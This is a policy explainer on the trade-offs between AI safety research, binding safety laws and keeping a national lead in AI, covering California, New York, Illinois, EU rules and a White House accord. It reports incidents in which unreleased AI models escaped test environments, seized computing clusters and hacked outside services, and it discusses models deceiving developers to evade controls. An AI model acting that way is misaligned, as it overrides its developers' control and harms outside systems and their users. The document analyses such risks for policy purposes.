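# Safety research, safety rules and a national lead in AI: the policy options for managing AI risk

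## Three ways to manage AI risk, and why they compete

Governments have three main ways to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They can pay for safety research, which makes AI models less likely to cause harm or makes the danger easier to detect. They can impose binding rules, meaning legal duties with a penalty for breach. Or they can try to keep their own country ahead of its rivals, so that companies subject to its laws build the most powerful systems first. A government can do all three at once, but they compete for the same computing power, specialists, time and political goodwill, so more of one often means less of another.

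All three approaches mainly affect frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. These companies' main input is compute, which consists of specialised chips and the data centres and electricity needed to run them. According to figures cited by the economist Gan in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

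### An example of each option

Gan counts alignment, interpretability and testing as safety research. Alignment tries to give models the aims their makers want, and interpretability studies a model's inner workings. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds outside researchers to work on alignment through its Alignment Project. According to the UK government's February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had reached over £27 million, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are also backers, so AI companies help pay for independent work on their own products. According to AISI's web page for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though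 the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is an example of a binding rule. It covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime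 without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capability. A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty.

The third option relies heavily on export controls, which are legal limits on selling or renting advanced chips and chip-making tools to other countries. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that exporters now need a licence if they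 know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where the agency sees a risk that they will be diverted.

Export controls lengthen the American lead in AI by slowing foreign competitors. Other measures aim to speed up American developers. For example, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, includes more electricity and faster construction of data centres in its programme for extending the lead.

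### The dangers

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by cause into three groups: misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm; misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend; and systemic risk, in which AI causes harm by changing whole societies, for instance by concentrating power in a few hands. The debate over safety research, safety rules and a national lead is mainly about one danger from each group.

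Misuse is the easiest risk to picture. IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and outperformed human virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Misuse is most worrying where attack is easier than defence, because a new ability may spread before anyone has built protection against it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. A small-scale preview came in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears what a more capable group of models with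 similar faults could do.

The third danger is domination by a hostile state. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers, that powerful AI may remove that need, and that the same systems will shift the military balance. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the Chinese developers it warns about, but that does not make the argument wrong. IFP notes a domestic version of the danger, in which a company whose internal models are far ahead of what the public can use holds a great deal of power over its own society.

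No option covers all three dangers well.

| Danger | Safety research | Binding rules | National lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Produces better safeguards and better tests for dangerous abilities | Can oblige developers to test models and keep safeguards in place | Delays a hostile state's access to new abilities, but leaves the leader's own models open to abuse |
| Loss of control | Main target | Can require assessments, incident reports and delay, but cannot supply a missing technical solution | Helps only through the time it buys |
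| Domination by a hostile state | Helps little | Help little, apart from rules on security | Main target |

Alignment research does little to prevent domination, because a model that reliably does what its operator wants will also do what a repressive government wants. National rules do not bind developers in other countries. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Anthropic points out that users can then remove the developer's safeguards. A national lead does not ensure that the leading country's own systems are safe; the July incident, for example, began inside an American company.

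### What a lead is

People in this debate measure a national lead in AI by how long a rival country's best developers would need to reach the level the leading country's developers have now.

That time depends on what the leader does in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A likely reason is that followers learn from leaders by reading their papers, copying their models' answers or stealing their methods, and a leader that has stopped produces nothing new to copy. Similarly, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of restraint between two countries, finds that a follower closes the gap faster if it relies little on learning from the leader.

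A company's lead differs from a national lead because its nearest competitor may be in the same country. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of its closest American competitor and eight months ahead of the best Chinese company, and all three advance at the same rate. If the first company pauses alone for three months, it falls a month behind its American competitor, while the national lead shrinks only from eight months to six. If a law makes both American companies pause for three months, the first stays two months ahead of the second, but the national lead shrinks to five months.

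A company that shows restraint alone mostly puts itself at a disadvantage, while a rule that binds all domestic competitors shifts the disadvantage to the country. Governments can deal with the problem between companies by law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether they need to, by modelling two profit-seeking firms and working out when they would slow to a safe pace by themselves. Countries have no common legislature, so restraint on both sides requires an agreement that each can verify.

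As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind. AI does a growing share of AI research, and Amodei writes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building more capable ones, is starting to happen across the industry. If this speeds up research, a lead of the same number of months will mean a wider gap in ability.

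### Where the options compete

The competition is clearest over compute. Gan models a developer that divides its chips among paying customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI models able to do more. In the starting scenario, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, customers 45 percent and safety research 5 percent. These shares are assumptions and don't describe any particular company, but they illustrate the trade-off. Doubling the safety share would mean cutting capability research's compute by a tenth or customers' compute by a ninth.

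AI developers have an incentive to do too little safety work, because part of the danger a company creates by moving fast falls on everyone else, and the company has no commercial reason to take that part into account. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this part the hazard externality. Externalities of this kind are a standard reason for regulation, as with pollution.

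Skilled staff are also scarce. People who can work out why a model misbehaves can often help build a stronger one, and governments need some of them to read the risk assessments that a law requires. IFP wants Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. The three approaches compete less over money. The £27 million in the British fund is tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Anthropic says the Chinese government has put into AI and semiconductors.

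Making a system safe takes extra time or money, or reduces its performance. This burden is known as the safety tax, and any months a country spends on it shorten its lead. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so nobody knows how many months a given level of safety would take. Gan builds a whole analysis on this gap. A strict limit on danger would cause only a short delay if such research is productive, but could cause a delay of years if it is not. Lawmakers have to write the rule before finding out which is true.

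Political support may be the hardest of the four to share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a US narrative of a race with China, and quotes the Trump administration's resolve to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win it. Politicians who accept that narrative will tend to see safety rules as helping China. Anthropic, which favours a lead, also expects governments to be reluctant to adopt safety policy if the two countries are nearly level. But IFP worries that public anger after an AI disaster could produce crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres, that would hurt the lead and might do little for safety.

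### Where they help each other

These approaches do not always conflict. The clearest example is security, where protecting a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, serves both safety and the national lead. Anyone who steals the weights has the model without paying to develop it. California's law requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights, and IFP lists guidelines for protecting weights under the heading of extending the American lead.

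A lead can also provide time for safety research and caution. *Agreements Have a Clock* says a lead "buys time to respond, because a follower must first erase it". But the leader doesn't have to use the time that way. A company or country that uses its lead only for capability research gains no safety from being ahead, unless it later pauses that work and uses the time it has left for safety.

Slowing down may shrink the US lead less than it seems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would slow down too, because the American models they could steal or distil (use the answers to train their own models) would be weaker. How much they would slow depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is disputed.

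Some policies largely avoid the trade-off. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose avoiding heavy regulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate well later if necessary. IFP also looks for measures that would be worth having even if the worst risks never appear. It combines all three options in a package of transparency laws, research into how to verify what other countries' developers are doing, and tighter chip controls.

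### The positions and the questions

There are five main positions in the debate. One group argues that democracies must keep a national lead, because the country that builds the most capable systems will shape the rules for them. A second group wants binding safety rules first, because it thinks developers under competitive pressure will not restrain themselves. A third gives priority to safety research, arguing that neither a law nor a lead can make a system safe if nobody knows how. A fourth opposes racing, which means developing as fast as possible to beat a rival, because it sees the race itself as a main source of danger. A fifth favours pacing, which means developing more slowly than one could, without stopping, while trying to keep the lead.

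Supporters can combine these approaches or move between them. Anthropic called for a longer American lead in May 2026, and in September its chief executive called for slower development. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* also lists approaches outside these three, such as dropping export controls to keep China dependent on American chips, or shutting down AI development entirely.

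The five disagree partly about values, such as how bad a loss of control would be compared with a world under authoritarian rule. But much of the dispute is about facts: whether competition makes developers less safe, how long the lead is and how much it can improve safety, whether safety rules would make a country lose that lead, and whether the leading country can set norms that others will follow.

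## The case for keeping a national lead

Supporters of a national lead argue that staying ahead makes AI safer, as well as making a country richer and stronger. They give four reasons: a lead gives a country time to be cautious, keeps decisive military power away from authoritarian governments, strengthens the country's bargaining position, and lets it shape the norms that other countries follow. The arguments point to different policies, and someone can accept one and reject the others.

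Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made all four arguments in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the geopolitics chapter of *Situational Awareness*. That 165-page essay, published in June 2024, is about the approach of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds its forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where Aschenbrenner expected tight security but commercial deals and looser export controls followed. Although parts of the essay have dated, its case for a lead is still one of the fullest.

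### Time for caution

Aschenbrenner expects recursive self-improvement to bring an "intelligence explosion", a short period of sharply faster progress. Developers may then need to slow down at critical moments, for example by delaying six months to get more assurance that a system is safe, or by moving a large share of their computing power from capability research to alignment. A country with a two-year lead could use part of it to do this, but one with a two-month lead would have no margin and would go through the most dangerous period at full speed for fear of its rival.

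Today's lead lies between those two cases. On the AI Futures Project's estimate, a six-month halt would use up about half of it.

Amodei made a similar argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He thought it untenable to stop AI development or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democracies stopped. But he thought democracies could hold authoritarian countries back for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. Democracies could then use their lead to build AI more carefully, and a common legal framework could restrain competition between their own companies. In this version of the argument, the lead allows democracies to adopt domestic safety rules without falling behind. By September, Amodei wanted to start using that lead and called for slower development that would still leave the United States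 ahead.

### Keeping decisive power from authoritarian governments

Aschenbrenner argues that a modest lead in superintelligence could decide a war. He compares it with the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but a US-led coalition of roughly equal size defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to the coalition's military technology, which was some 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If AI systems compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in AI could create an equally large gap.

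In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines an AI system equivalent to 100 million geniuses, with ten million working on weapons research, ten million on making drones, ten million on military strategy and so on. He writes that a country three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

The argument also concerns repression at home. Anthropic points out that AI could replace the human enforcers on whom dictators rely, and Aschenbrenner adds that this could let a dictatorship last indefinitely. Past dictatorships were never permanent, partly because armies could stage coups and populations could rebel. Robotic soldiers and police who obeyed a single leader would remove both threats. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants to preserve democratic institutions, which let a society discover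 and correct its mistakes.

However, democracies only need to keep up, rather than lead, to avoid conquest. Amodei wants them to lead because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a small advantage might grow until nobody could catch up. A democratic lead also would not directly protect people in China, whose government could use somewhat weaker systems against them. Amodei accepts this, and writes that even a stable balance of power could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

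Amodei also worries about the leading countries. In his ranking of who might use AI to seize power, democracies with advanced AI come second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies are also on the list. AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could bypass the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. A leading democracy could stop being democratic this way, so Amodei wants strict limits on what democracies may do with AI, including a complete ban on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

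### Bargaining strength

Aschenbrenner thinks an international treaty, which many people would prefer to a contest for the lead, would be too unstable while the race is close. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a lead of a few months in superintelligence is decisive, a country that broke an AI agreement could gain an overwhelming advantage, and each side would expect the other to cheat.

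He would therefore wait until an American victory was clear and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

The Trump administration claims, more modestly, that being ahead gets China to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, its main spokesman on this, said during the two presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026 that the countries could have a "wholesome" dialogue on AI because the United States was "in the lead" (CNBC, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). More talks followed, and *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported the next American proposal in October. By November, the two governments had set up a dialogue on "super intelligence"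 (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). It includes exchanges on how to test advanced models and communication about serious incidents, but no commitment to slow development.

These talks are consistent with Bessent's explanation, but other explanations fit equally well. The Chinese news site Guancha reported in *美财长大放厥词* (2026) that China's foreign ministry said in May that two major AI powers ought to work together on developing and governing the technology. Both governments also have reasons to cooperate regardless of who is ahead. According to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026), the protocol they discussed in Beijing was for keeping powerful models out of the hands of hostile non-state groups, which threaten both countries. China has not had to slow its AI development so far, so the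 talks are a weak test of how much a country can obtain by being ahead.

### Shaping norms

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) sets out the most developed plan for turning a lead into international norms, which it calls an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. This would give the coalition a clear advantage, even if only temporarily. It would use that advantage to become militarily superior, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, those outside would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

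Amodei compares the offer with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner also relies on the nuclear precedent, in which countries received help with peaceful nuclear power in exchange for joining a regime against the spread of nuclear weapons, and American military power backed the arrangement.

By June 2026 Amodei's proposed coalition had become more like a club with rules. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, defend each other, and reject the use of AI for repression. Each would keep authority over its own affairs, and countries less like the founding democracies could join once they met the standards.

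The incentives in these plans may be less attractive to Beijing than expected. Aschenbrenner would promise China noninterference, but in 2024 Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to open channels of information that autocracies could not block, and that uncensored AI would help dissidents. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomes this as a peaceful route to democratic reform. A Chinese government that expected such an effort would have little reason to trust a promise of noninterference.

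### Safety or strength

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead partly because the leader could then give some of it up. The US government has mostly wanted one for other reasons. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a race for "global dominance" whose winner will gain economic and military benefits. In its opening quotation, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. The plan calls for faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and it treats heavy regulation as an obstacle to these goals.

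The plan addresses safety. Of its 30 headings, one covers research on interpretability, control and robustness, two cover the evaluation of AI systems, and another covers biosecurity. But the introduction presents winning as the goal and does not mention slowing down once the country is ahead.

The White House also expects norms to spread differently from how Amodei does. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards, and it wants allies to build on American chips, models and applications. It would gain influence through market share and attach no safety conditions to membership. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a Washington think tank's commentary on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri sees a tension between calling for dominance and asking allies to depend on American technology. Foreign governments already worry that Washington will use their dependence against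 them.

Bessent, who describes himself as one of the key people in charge of US AI policy, told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Guancha reports that he ranked this above concerns about safety and lost jobs. In September he said that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). President Trump has issued similar warnings, aimed largely at people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI down. The administration still acknowledges the dangers, and in October Bessent said that AI companies must own their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

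The difference in purpose leads to different policies. Selling American chips abroad can extend a lead in market share, but selling them to the rival shortens a lead measured in time. The Action Plan includes tighter enforcement of export controls, but the administration has also let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips, the H200, to China. Amodei compares arguments for such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The two sides would also disagree about what to do with a comfortable lead. Those who want a reserve of time will eventually use it, which those who want dominance will see as a loss.

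### What the time argument requires

Of the four arguments, the one about time makes the most direct claim that a lead improves safety. It can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The leading country is far enough ahead to slow down, or move resources to safety work, without losing the lead.
2. While it is ahead, it would actually do so.
3. The effort to gain or keep the lead does not speed up the rival enough to cancel the time gained.
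4. Therefore, seeking a lead gives the leading country more time for safety than it would otherwise have.

The first premise also depends on how well each country protects its research and models. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that poor security in American laboratories made it easy for China to steal their main research secrets, or even the trained models. If a rival can steal these, the true lead is much shorter than a comparison of published models suggests.

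The second premise, that the country would use its lead to slow down, has the least support in current American policy. The temptation to press on may be greatest when caution matters most, because the systems will then be worth more to companies and armies. A company that slows down alone mostly hurts itself, so the country would probably also need a rule that applies to all companies. Amodei wants such a rule, but the White House has concentrated on removing regulation, and its dialogue with China does not commit the United States to slowing down.

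As for the third premise, Aschenbrenner himself expects the Chinese government to mount an all-out effort once it sees American AI companies earning enormous revenues and building vast data centres. A visible all-out American effort could therefore prompt the Chinese one.

How a country gets its lead also matters. Suppose American developers will reach a dangerous level of ability in 24 months and Chinese developers in 30. If export controls delay the Chinese by six months, the lead grows from six months to twelve and the Americans still have 24 months to prepare. If American developers speed up by six months instead, the lead also grows to twelve months, but the dangerous systems arrive in 18. A six-month pause at that point would restore the original timetable, with China six months behind.

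The pause might still be useful, because researchers would spend it working with more advanced systems. Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were less advanced, and he likens safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Even so, a lead gained by slowing the rival is better for safety than an equal lead gained by racing, as long as the rival does not respond by trying harder.

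### Would a Chinese lead be so harmful?

The argument about authoritarian power assumes that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that the argument's supporters have asserted this more than shown it. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, does not want the United States to stop, and he agrees that democracies need enough AI capability to defend themselves and deter attack. He criticizes a passage in Amodei's September essay, which warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" because Chinese projects would take risks with alignment and, even if they avoided disaster, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

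One of Bauschard's complaints is that nobody has defined "lead". A country can be ahead in benchmark scores, cyberattack, cyberdefence, robotics, manufacturing or the everyday use of AI, and different countries may lead in each. The best model in September may be second best in October. Bauschard proposes that a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter. Judging a claimed lead requires knowing whether the capability works outside a benchmark, whether it can defeat the other side's countermeasures, and how long the lead will last.

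He also argues that a better model does not lead directly to military domination, because drones require minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines, which a high benchmark score does not provide. Finally, he thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that advanced AI will escape human control while assuming that it will remain an obedient weapon in Chinese hands.

The charge of contradiction is the easiest to answer, because the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. If Chinese developers lose control of their systems, everyone is in danger, and if they keep control, their government gains the power to dominate. A Chinese lead could therefore be harmful in either case, though this does not show that American developers would keep control of their own systems.

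In earlier essays, Amodei defines the lead that matters as a lead in AI that can do research, including research on AI itself, because progress in weapons, robots and factories would follow from it. He doubts that the obvious defences would protect a country without this lead. Nuclear weapons might not deter a rival whose AI could locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect missile launches. Defences against drones, cyberattacks and propaganda would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's. A country that fell behind might also never catch up.

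This answers Bauschard's question about what the lead is in. It is weaker as proof of harm because it relies on forecasts about systems nobody has built. Amodei concedes that the nuclear deterrent may hold but argues that the stakes are too high to count on it. That is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it does little to show how dangerous a small Chinese lead would be. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI research accelerates very rapidly. If it does not, a country would probably need years to turn better models into better armies, and its rival could use those years to respond.

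The reply also worsens another difficulty, which is that the more decisive a lead would be, the more reason the country behind has to prevent it by force. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that China might move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives to strike first, for instance by disabling the other side's computing clusters, would be "tremendous". He hopes his proposed deal would remove them, but he would offer it only once an American victory was clear, by which time China would already have had its strongest reason to attack.

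## The case for binding safety rules

A national lead in AI gives a country time, but it doesn't make the country's companies use that time for safety. Supporters of binding rules think that requires a law, because developers ignore harm to others and lose business if they are more careful than their competitors. A common rule, which applies to every competitor at once, removes that disadvantage.

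### Why voluntary care falls short

Suppose a hypothetical company could delay a new model by two months for more thorough testing, which would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. On average, the testing would prevent $1 billion of harm. But the company expects to bear only a tenth of the cost of any disaster, through lawsuits and lost business, so the testing is worth just $100 million to it. The delay would cost it $400 million, including $320 million in sales lost to competitors that release their models in the meantime, so it would skip the testing if it considered only its profits.

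If a law makes every company delay, no company loses sales to competitors, and the cost to each falls to $80 million. That is less than the $100 million each gains, so even a selfish company should prefer the law to no law. It would do even better if it alone ignored the law, so the law needs a penalty. If the company expected to bear only a twentieth of the harm, the testing would be worth only $50 million to it, and it would have reason to oppose the law even though society would still gain. Companies may therefore sincerely support some rules and oppose others.

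Liability law addresses the same problem by making companies pay for harm afterwards. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that July's attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). But a company cannot pay out more than it owns, victims have to prove what caused their loss, and compensation cannot undo a mass killing. These limits matter most for the largest disasters, so many supporters of regulation want rules as well as liability.

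Companies sometimes hold back without being forced. In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "pacing our progress" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The next day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Without a law, executives decide each time whether to hold back, under whatever commercial pressure they face.

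### From disclosure to limits on development

Safety rules range from duties to publish information to limits on what a company may build. Stronger rules can prevent more harm, but the people who write and enforce them need to know more.

One of the weaker options is a law that requires each company to publish a safety framework, which is its own plan for finding and managing serious risks. Outsiders can then compare companies' plans. If the law also requires a company to follow its plan, as California's does, officials can enforce the plan. But because the company writes the plan itself, it can comply fully with the law even if the plan is careless.

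Amodei explains why Anthropic nevertheless favoured this approach in 2023 and 2024. Regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated costs and benefits, a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. People also often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Detailed rules written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write more precise rules.

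Incident reports add evidence about what has gone wrong. Other developers can use them to look for the same fault, and officials can use them to see whether small failures are becoming more common. But reports cannot prevent the first accident, and a company can only report what it notices.

What the law counts as an incident also matters. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury resulting from stolen model weights or a loss of control. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the July attack on Hugging Face, so a company would have to report a similar event only if it involved this kind of deception. Many of the most informative near misses could fall outside the definition.

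Independent audits check whether a company does what it claims to do, so they can catch a developer that has published a good plan and ignored it. But if the company's own plan is the standard, an auditor may certify the company for following a weak plan. Companies that choose and pay their auditors can also look for lenient ones, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

A stronger rule would require approval before release. In June 2026 Amodei argued that AI had become dangerous enough to justify this, and proposed a system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Under a proposal Anthropic published with his essay, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government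 could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in these four areas, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

The objection that regulators know too little is strongest here. Aircraft inspectors have decades of crash investigations and well-understood physics to draw on, but there is no agreed test for whether people will be able to control a new AI model. Amodei's evidence is best on cyberattacks, where he cites the abilities of Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. He writes only that biological risks may soon follow and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. His proposal would allow private evaluators, authorised and inspected by the government, to do the testing. That would ease the shortage of expertise within government, but the evaluators would still lack an agreed test for control.

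Approval before release also comes too late for some dangers. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Preventing such incidents requires rules on how companies train, test and use models internally.

Limits on risk or speed can reach that earlier stage. With a risk limit, the government sets the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe and developers must show that their risk is below it, which requires estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. A speed limit, such as a ceiling on the computing power used in training, is easier to check and works even if nobody knows which model will turn out to be dangerous. But computing power is a rough measure of danger, because better methods produce more capable models with the same chips, and a ceiling delays useful models along with harmful ones. In his June essay, Amodei accepts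 that tougher measures may become necessary if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, though he does not propose such limits there.

### The laws so far

American laws on frontier AI safety come from the states, and they mostly require disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires safety plans and risk summaries, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

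New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. According to a summary in the trade publication The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

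Illinois has gone further with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. All three state laws may depend on the outcome of a dispute over whether federal law should override them.

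The European Union's AI Act applies to a wider group of models and gives regulators more power. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

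Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce these duties. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company does not need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission's power to restrict one afterwards makes the EU closer to a licensing system than any of the states is.

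For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, while a fine of $1 million is less than half an hour's sales. In the invented example above, a company could save $300 million by skipping the tests, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision. The state laws therefore rely on other pressures, such as bad publicity, employees who speak out, and published promises that can be used as evidence in court.

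The EU's law may soon face its first serious test. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, even the strictest of these laws does not cover the kind of incident that has caused the most alarm.

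### The White House Accord

The US government has chosen voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed.

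webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the document, which has the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they must ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
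2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

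On paper, the accord is stronger than the state laws in some ways. It commits companies to stop their models from hacking into other systems, as some models did during tests this summer, and to undergo outside audits more than a year before Illinois will require them. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so the public and the government have to rely on the company's account of the results. The accord also has no common standard for passing an audit.

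| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published | Documentation for the Commission | None |
| Incident reports to government | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | None |
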